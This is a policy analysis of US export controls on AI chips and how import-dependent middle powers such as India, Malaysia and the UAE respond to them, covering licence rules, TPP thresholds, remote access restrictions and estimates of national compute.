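# How import-dependent middle powers respond to AI chip export controls

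## AI chips, export controls and the countries that depend on imports

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) sold by Nvidia or AMD. Companies and governments install thousands of these chips in data centres, and the processing capacity this gives them, known as compute, limits what AI work they can do. Most countries make no advanced AI chips and buy them from a few US companies. Since October 2022 the United States has placed export controls on these chips, which forbid sending them abroad, or passing them on, without a government licence. It designed the controls to keep advanced compute from China but has since extended them to many other buyers.

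India, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia all have to plan around US export controls on AI chips. Their governments can try to make chips at home, accept US conditions in return for access, or keep working ties with both Washington and Beijing. How good each option looks depends heavily on who makes the parts of a chip and how far US law applies to products made in Taiwan.

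### From a US design to a data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell GPUs in the United States but owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Its engineers need electronic design automation software to lay out and check the circuits. The main suppliers are Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Siemens EDA. The US government can unilaterally block a chip at the design stage. According to *US–China Tech Rivalry* (Sharma, 2025), the Commerce Department did this to Chinese designers in May 2025 by ordering all three firms to stop supplying China. It dropped the order that July.

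The design then goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs). Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints*, the current leading AI chips use nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres. TSMC makes the logic die, the part that does the computing, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and Taiwan's government could stop the chip at this stage.

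The Dutch government could do the same, though more slowly. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print circuits this fine, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. According to MacroPolo, a research group, one machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML needs Dutch export licences, and Sharma describes how the US government pressed the Dutch government to refuse them for the most advanced tools bound for China. A Dutch refusal would have little effect on chips already in production in Taiwan, but it would keep a newcomer from starting production, which matters to any country considering its own advanced fab.

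AI chips need very fast memory beside the logic die. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM at about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs by the end of 2025. Four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all the supply in the second half of that year, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The South Korean government could block AI chip production by restricting HBM, and the US government has already shown that it can block sales of Korean memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, after which a new round of US controls effectively closed that market.

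TSMC joins the logic and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a technique called CoWoS packaging. The same four designers take 80 to 85% of CoWoS capacity, but they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs also need those wafers. An Indian or Emirati firm with its own chip design could therefore try to outbid a phone maker for wafers, but would have a much harder time getting memory and packaging.

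The finished chips go into servers, which are installed in a data centre, for example in the Malaysian state of Johor. The importing country's government has direct control over the chips only at this last step, through permits, land and electricity. Some importers also do earlier work in the supply chain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Showdown* describes Malaysia and Singapore as growing centres for assembling and testing chips. But large firms in Taiwan, the United States and China do that work too, so a refusal by either country would delay production and make it more expensive, while a refusal by ASML or TSMC would stop it.

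### How US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

US law covers a GPU that TSMC finishes in Taiwan and a distributor ships to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the chip rules, sets out the grounds in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The regulations apply to everything inside the United States and to US-origin goods wherever they are. They also apply to foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of the value in most cases, or more than 10% if the goods are going to an embargoed country such as Iran. Under the foreign direct product rule, they apply to certain goods with no US content.

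For AI chips the foreign direct product rule asks three things:

- **What is it?** The item must be a chip, computer or component in one of the advanced computing categories that BIS controls.
- **How did someone make it?** Either the item is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which a major component is itself a product of such technology. One essential machine is enough.
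- **Where is it going?** The answer can be anywhere in the world.

The second question gives the rule its wide reach, because no advanced fab works without US-derived tools. A country therefore cannot escape US jurisdiction by designing a chip at home and sending the design to TSMC. If the chip is powerful enough to fall into a controlled category, BIS can require a licence before TSMC ships it to the firm that designed it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The Trump administration then declined to enforce it, which put the worldwide scope in some doubt. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 removed that doubt. It rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC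 Design*.

Whether an export covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, which are listed in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A contains members of the international control regimes and close partners, B covers most of the world, D contains countries that raise particular security concerns, and E contains the embargoed states. Subgroup D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, includes China. India has been in the favoured subgroup A:5 since 2018. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* explains that this opened up more exceptions under which sellers can ship without applying for a licence. Saudi Arabia is in group D, while Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are only in B.

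A favourable country group gives limited protection from AI chip controls. In July, BIS (2026) moved the UAE from two of the D subgroups to A:5, a much more favourable group. But according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, the same rule names the UAE and keeps the licence requirement for AI chips, except where every recipient is on a list of approved entities. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also added licence requirements by name for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although none of them is in group D. It cited the risk of diversion (the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them).

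US jurisdiction over AI chips continues after they are sold. If a Singaporean distributor sends servers on to Jakarta, BIS calls that a re-export. If a data centre in Johor sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia, or puts them to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Both can require a US licence even when no American is involved. Ownership matters as well as location. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* cites May 2026 guidance confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it takes delivery in a third country. Until recently such a company could rent the chips instead, but the November 2026 rule restricts that too. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

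The system therefore leaves few gaps on paper, but enforcing it abroad requires the host country's help. BIS may send officials to check a buyer before granting a licence, or to see whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Under BIS's own regulations, those officials must respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and they have no right to enter a warehouse in Johor, for example.

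### Which countries are import-dependent middle powers

Scholars have never agreed on what makes a middle power. Some define it by population and wealth, others by how a state behaves. Here the term means a state with enough influence to bargain with the great powers but not enough to set the rules alone. Singapore fits this definition slightly less well because it is a city-state, but the US government listens to it more than to most states its size because it is a port, a financial centre and a site for data centres.

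A country is import-dependent here if it buys nearly all its advanced AI chips from abroad and controls no step in making them that others would struggle to replace. The second condition is needed because nearly every country imports Nvidia's GPUs, including the Netherlands and Taiwan. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, so both can respond to a threat with one of their own. China is also excluded because it is a great power and the target of the controls, so it faces a different choice from a country that Washington wants as a customer.

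South Korea and Japan are harder to classify. *Chips, Code, and Control* (Abhivardhan and Panda, 2026) groups them with India and Singapore as middle powers that can gain now that technological competition has divided into two contests, one over chips and the other over AI models, data and cloud services. That grouping is fair for diplomacy, but South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply equipment that fabs everywhere need. Neither country should therefore be grouped with Brazil or Thailand when assessing which countries can be cut off from AI chips.

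### Three responses, and what theory predicts

Domestic production can mean building fabs or designing chips for a foreign foundry to make. A country can invest heavily in fabs without making any AI chips. The $15 billion India committed in 2024 went to three plants focused on 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind what a GPU requires. Alignment means accepting US conditions on chips, customers or partners in return for access. Hedging means keeping working ties with rival powers so that no single one can cut off something essential. Governments combine these approaches. Abhivardhan and Panda describe a type of state that joins a US-led semiconductor coalition while quietly letting Chinese cloud services into its commercial sectors.

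Three bodies of work bear on how a government will respond. The oldest is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which grew out of Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman argued that trade gives a state influence because the state can threaten to interrupt it. The influence is greater the more the partner gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful it would be for the partner to find another supplier or do without. Firms in the partner country that depend on the trade will also press their government to stay on good terms. If this holds for chips, an importer that buys from one country will try to spread its purchases or make its own, and will try harder as its dependence grows. Where it can't, it will adjust its policy to suit the seller without waiting for an explicit threat. A heavily dependent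 country that did neither would be evidence against his argument.

Hirschman considered pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at the whole network. They argue that economic networks tend to become lopsided because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

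Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub, as well as authority over it. They compare SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, with the internet. Through SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and exclude them, so long as the allies agreed. Washington could also monitor the internet, but it had no legal means of cutting other countries off. For chips, it has the legal means through BIS. It can also see some of the trade, because the November 2026 rule lets US-headquartered companies receive chips in the five newly listed countries without a licence only if the seller reports the transaction.

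Neither of Farrell and Newman's two case studies covered chips, and their evidence on supply chains was only anecdotal. Still, their argument clearly implies that importers should mostly comply, and that attempts to escape should be slow, expensive and rarely successful for a country acting alone. This is a gloomier prediction than Hirschman's. Switching from Nvidia to AMD does not help, because the same government has authority over both. Networks of this kind also resist change in the short to medium term, and anyone who wants to build an alternative has to persuade many others to move at the same time. If one of the eight replaced US chips within a few years at a bearable cost, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

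Farrell and Newman argued against the more hopeful view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye that interdependence tends to leave both sides vulnerable and that lopsided networks even out over time. On that view, a large buyer such as India or Saudi Arabia should be able to win better terms as its orders grow, because Nvidia needs customers too.

The third body of work is by Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a Malaysian political scientist, who developed an account of hedging in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) by comparing how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. A hedging state deliberately pursues policies that counteract one another, such as deepening trade with one power while building security ties with the other, so that it has something to fall back on if relations with either power go badly. Kuik thought that small states could do this only when no immediate threat drives them to seek a protector,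 no rigid ideological blocs exist, and no all-out rivalry forces them to choose sides. On this account, importers will buy US chips, keep Chinese partners, and avoid saying which they prefer until Washington or Beijing makes that impossible. A government that picked a side before it had to would be evidence against the account.

Whether and when importing countries buy Chinese AI chips can help distinguish these accounts. Hirschman would expect a country to buy some as soon as they were usable, simply to have a second supplier. Farrell and Newman would expect it to hold back as long as buying them put its access to US chips at risk. Kuik would expect it to buy them where the US government was least likely to object, and to say little about the purchases.

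## Finding out which US licences a country's chip orders need

Before a government can choose among these responses, it has to know which of its country's chip orders need a US licence. The seller usually applies for the licence, but officials in the importing country also need to know, because a licence requirement can delay a data centre's chips or block them. No single document has been enough to show which orders need a licence, because BIS has rewritten the chip rules repeatedly since 2022, and for 18 months the published regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had announced it would not enforce.

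### How BIS measures a chip

US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP. Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) explains the formula to local companies in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No 1/2025* (2025). TPP is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the input numbers. (A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third.) The doubling follows an industry convention that counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets normally follow this convention already, so an official can calculate TPP by multiplying the listed speed by the bit length.

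Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. BIS does not use the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The main controlled category starts at a TPP of 4,800, so the H100 has more than three times that threshold.

The applicant adds up the TPP of every chip in the order and enters the total on the licence application, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. An order of 1,000 H100s comes to 15.8 million TPP.

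### The 2022 and 2023 rules

BIS released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and some took effect the same day. A lawyers' summary in JD Supra (2022) described China as their direct target. Buyers in Mumbai, Johor or Riyadh could still order H100s without a licence. The controls covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China.

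A year later BIS closed that gap and extended the controls to other countries. It released the new rules on 17 October 2023 and described them as reinforcing the controls on China. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), connection speed no longer determined whether a chip needed a licence, and sellers needed licences for country groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in it, so their AI chip orders needed US licences from 17 November 2023. India, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in none of the three groups.

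The 2023 rule also introduced an ownership test. A company needed a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. From then on, a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor needed a licence to import H100s, while a Malaysian-owned one on the same street did not.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: three tiers and a national cap

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The rule also required a licence for the weights (the learned parameters) of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, contrasted this with earlier controls,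 which focused on China and a few other countries. Under the new rule, the US government would decide how many chips a country could import, where companies could install them and how they had to secure them.

The top tier was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and had no national caps. The bottom tier was the D:5 countries and Macau, which could expect to be refused licences. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India and the seven other importers considered here.

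Each middle-tier country had a cap of about 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 together. In H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Every country in the tier had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic allowance as Singapore, with about six million. A country could get more chips through two routes that did not count against its allowance.

One exemption covered small orders. Under the terms BIS published, a single recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A university or start-up could use the exemption if it had no Chinese parent. The limit applied to a recipient's total from all sellers, so splitting an order among several sellers did not help.

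The other route was for approved data centre operators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) presents this route as part of a bargain in which those willing to accept security conditions get more chips. A company based in a top-tier country could get one approval that covered many countries, while an Indian company needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), the operators' basic security obligations were to start on 15 January 2026, eight months after most of the rule's other requirements.

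The caps would therefore have hurt local data centre companies more than American ones. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) listed Johor, India, Brazil and the Middle East among the places where the caps could disrupt plans for large AI data centres. SemiAnalysis did not expect the caps to reduce total chip shipments by much, because US cloud companies could install more of the chips themselves, in the US or in their data centres abroad. An official who counted only the chips arriving in the country would have missed this shift in ownership from local to US companies.

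### The gap between the regulations and their enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so India's cap of 50,000 chips never took effect. But BIS did not remove the rule's text from the regulations. CustomsMobile's copy, last checked in August 2026, still contained instructions for applicants to calculate the TPP for each country with a national allocation. Someone in New Delhi who read only the regulations would have planned around a limit that BIS was not applying.

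The announcement also caused confusion about Chinese-owned companies. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 ownership test into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the ownership test had gone too. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the ownership test, which was older than the Diffusion Rule, still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule.

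The guidance required a licence for new chip shipments to a country's Chinese-owned data centres. But genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with US rules could keep using and servicing their existing chips, at least "until further notice". The guidance offered no amnesty to sellers who had misread the rules in the meantime, and referred them to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

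### The November 2026 rule

BIS published its replacement on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the term. Its "advanced SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

The rule replaces the worldwide licence requirement with a list of destinations. It restores the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster notes, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five countries, chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets the reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one to do the same. This puts local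 companies at a disadvantage to American ones, as the Diffusion Rule would have done, although this rule sets no national cap.

BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 in July 2026. That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips there, so the July rule names the UAE to keep the requirement in place.

| Importing country | Licence because of destination, from November 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence because of destination, December 2026 |
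|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Middle tier | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand | No | Middle tier | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Middle tier | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | Middle tier | Yes, unless every recipient is on the approved list |

#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The rule's other main change concerns remote access, which means using chips over a network when they are in a data centre abroad. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the old position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. Under this position, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in Malaysia.

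Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that it covers data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

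"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. Over time, it will cover installations with fewer chips, because BIS fixed it in TPP and each new generation of chips is more powerful. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

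An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 more at a linked site in Kuala Lumpur, the total is 15.8 million TPP. How to count several Chinese customers is less clear. BIS's text refers to compute for "an entity", which could mean each customer separately, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies in the plural. The firm lists the threshold and how compute is added up among the key issues on which companies should consider commenting to BIS. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious operator would add up the compute it provides to all its Chinese-headquartered customers.

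The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If, for example, a data centre starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers two years after buying its chips, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale. Building the chips into foreign-made servers does not remove the requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

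One important exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a shopper or social media user sees. A data centre in Singapore would not need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese social media company for ranking videos, but would need one if the company used them to train a large language model. The same chips can do both tasks, so the operator will need to know what its customer is using them for.

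#### Deadlines and comments

Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese-headquartered customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop providing it or risk being refused future exports. Johnson describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales to get licences, but under BIS's text the period is for existing data centre services. Goods already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. A Malaysian company that ordered chips in October and was still waiting for them to leave the factory should not rely on either period.

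BIS will review the remote access applications case by case. The old advisory opinions may not protect an operator's past business. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule contains significant but contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access.

Governments and companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. The rule applies in the meantime because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards. BIS might still change the 12 million threshold or the method of counting linked data centres in response to comments. The rule also gives chip designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad, which matters for countries considering their own chip designs.

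### What the rule means for India

India is not one of the five named countries. It is in group A:5 and not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so the restored requirements do not apply to it, and the worldwide requirement no longer exists. An Indian company that orders AI chips for its own use in India therefore needs no US licence because of the destination, whether it orders 500 chips or 100,000. India is far better placed than it was under the Diffusion Rule and, as of December 2026, better placed than Singapore or Malaysia.

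Other parts of the rules still apply in India. A Chinese-owned company in Bengaluru has needed a licence for AI chips since 2023. An Indian cloud company that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered customers is subject to the remote access requirement. If an Indian distributor re-exports servers to Thailand or Saudi Arabia, the requirement for that destination applies.

India's exemption could also end quickly. The November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add any country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as new chip licence requirements, import restrictions and a move to a less favourable country group. India could therefore lose its exemption after a large diversion case there, even if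 its government had no part in it.

Sellers may add their own conditions. On 1 December 2026, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. An Indian neocloud may therefore have to let Nvidia check where its chips are even if it needs no licence.

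### Checking one order

The seller can tell the buyer whether the chips are in a controlled category. If they are, an official can check in four steps whether the order needs a licence. It needs one if a requirement applies at any step, so an order that clears one step still has to be checked against the others.

1. Check the destination, meaning the country where the chips will end up, not the port where they first arrive. Sellers need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for the five named countries, unless an exemption applies. Orders for the UAE depend on its approved list.

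2. Find the buyer's headquarters, then trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. If either is in a D:5 country or Macau, the order needs a licence in every country. A local company registration settles nothing, since a subsidiary can be Malaysian on paper and have its parent in Shenzhen.

3. Identify the end user, who may not be the buyer if a distributor or leasing company placed the order. Apply the ownership test again, then check the name against the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and institutions that need licences for US goods. In 2025 BIS extended this control to affiliates of certain listed companies. It then suspended the extension for a year, and BIS set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it issued another. The official should check which applies on the date of shipment. Military uses and weapons programmes can require a licence as well.

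4. Ask who will use the chips remotely. If the data centre will rent out capacity, add up the TPP going to customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, including capacity at linked sites. Above 12 million TPP the order needs a licence, unless the work is for commercial recommender systems.

Suppose an Indian-owned cloud company in Mumbai orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Hyderabad. India is not on the list of destinations, the company has no Chinese parent, and it does not appear on the Entity List. It plans to rent 600 of the chips to a Chinese-owned games company for training AI models. Those 600 chips total 9.48 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the order needs no licence. If the company then rents 200 more to a second Chinese-owned customer for similar work, the total rises to 12.64 million TPP and, on the cautious reading, the order now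 needs a licence.

The same order for Johor would need a licence at the first step if the buyer were Malaysian. If the buyer were American, the seller would only have to report the order, but the buyer would still need to count its Chinese customers. For Riyadh, even an American buyer would need a licence, because the exemption for US-headquartered companies covers only the five countries that BIS named in November.

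## Measuring a country's exposure and its bargaining power

The licence rules determine which chip orders the US government can stop. How much a stoppage would hurt a country depends on how much compute it already has, who controls that compute and how soon it needs more. The Tony Blair Institute suggests judging a technological dependence partly by how hard the supply would be to replace and how much damage its loss would do. AI chips are hard to replace almost everywhere, and Brookings (2026) considers full self-sufficiency in AI infeasible for nearly every country. Countries therefore differ much more in the damage they would suffer from losing the supply than in how easily they could replace it.

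### Three ways to count a country's compute

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separately examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. For example, a data centre in Mumbai can belong to an American company and run on Nvidia chips. India can inspect or tax the site because it is on Indian territory, but the US government can give orders to its owner and block further chip shipments.

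To answer these questions, Hawkins and colleagues took a census of nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. Three were American, three Chinese and three European. They counted cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, interconnected data centres, and found 225. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results:

- **Territory:** 132 of the regions had AI chips, and they were spread over 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were suitable for training models, and in the other nine only for running them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list.
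- **Ownership:** Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies.
- **Chip design:** Only the United States and China had AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the same research.

The ownership result partly follows from the choice of providers. No Indian, Malaysian or Emirati company was among the nine, so none of those countries could have passed. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningfully to their home countries' compute. The census also counts regions rather than chips and leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use.

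For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and recorded who operated each one, whatever the company's size. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the US share of value was 56%.

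Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value, so the US share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and used investment as a stand-in for compute because few projects publish their chip counts.

The newest public figures come from Epoch AI, which uses customs and production records to estimate where chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. An older Epoch AI dataset of individual clusters put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15% in May 2025. The two methods agree closely on the US share, but they are much less reliable for a country with a few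 large sites. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *GPU Clusters* that the cluster list covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity in March 2025. A newer list, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, covered about 44% by September 2026, at 86 sites.

Rankings built on these lists can badly overstate a country's compute by adding planned sites to existing ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with compute equal to 23.1 million H100s. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the whole world's AI compute at 17.1 million. Most of the UAE figure corresponds to a campus in Abu Dhabi that Epoch AI lists as planned for 2030. Nearly all of India's 1.2 million in the same ranking comes from one planned site.

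### India: a small public stock and a large planned one

India's main public programme is the IndiaAI Mission, under which private companies supply GPUs and the government subsidises their use. Reports put its size at about 38,000 to 45,000 GPUs. The lower figure is firmer because the government gave it after the third round of bidding, in late 2025. Higher totals may include GPUs offered but not yet installed. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 18,693 GPUs in the first round, including 12,896 H100s, and describes a new round for 10,000 more, under way in October 2026.

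If each of the 38,000 counts as one H100, India's public share of world compute is:

38,000 ÷ 17,100,000 ≈ 0.2%

This figure is rough because some of the GPUs are weaker than an H100 and others are stronger. Using 45,000 would raise it only to 0.3%.

So far India has allotted little of this capacity. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026) reports that the government told parliament in August it had allotted 9.318 million GPU hours to 237 projects. Divided among 38,000 GPUs, that is 245 hours each, or about ten days of continuous use. The government listed 20 model-building proposals separately, so the total may exclude their compute. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", even though bidders had offered H100s at about 140 rupees an hour. The government now plans to let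 the companies sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world. If the companies rent enough of it to customers headquartered in China, the US remote access rule will apply to them.

The IndiaAI GPUs are in India, and Indian companies such as Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta supply many of them, but foreign companies designed the chips. The census of nine cloud providers would not have counted any of these suppliers. The government itself has much less computing power. It has ordered a machine for Delhi of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 million trillion operations per second), equivalent to roughly 560 to 1,100 H100s, depending on the number format.

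The private sector's plans are far larger. Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, for 2027. Epoch AI estimates from the site's power supply that it would hold 450,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, or nearly 30 times the public stock. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* put the capacity of all India's data centres, for all purposes, at 1.5 gigawatts in April 2026. Foreign companies' capacity in India is harder to measure. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India with no identifiable US or Chinese operator, but many of these may have had an operator that the public record did not name.

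Indian companies also rent compute abroad, which counts of chips in India exclude. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, and the Takshashila Institution describes India's AI sector as running on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on Nvidia's chips. This dependence could do the fastest damage, because a US cloud company could close an account the same day, while a GPU in Hyderabad would keep working after a ban on new shipments. Buying a "sovereign" service from the same companies may not help much, since a Stanford HAI survey found that such services often leave a country dependent in a different way.

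#### If shipments to India stopped

If the United States stopped all shipments of AI chips to India in January 2027 but left cloud services alone, the 38,000 public GPUs would keep working. Given the weak uptake, most researchers and start-ups would notice little at first. The 10,000 GPUs in the new bidding round would not arrive unless they were already in the country, and Reliance's site at Jamnagar would have power but no chips.

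Replacing worn-out chips would become a problem more slowly. The government is buying five years of GPU time in the new round, which is a reasonable guess at a chip's useful life. If chips last that long, India would need about 7,600 new GPUs a year to keep its public stock at 38,000. Without new chips, it would fall behind other countries well before the old ones wore out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew as fast, India's public share would fall from 0.2% to under 0.04% in two years, even if none of its chips failed.

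India's exposure is therefore mostly in what it plans to build, so a long interruption would be much more serious than a short one. A threat to delay licences could be effective if it came just before Reliance placed a large order.

### Malaysia: a large industry with foreign customers

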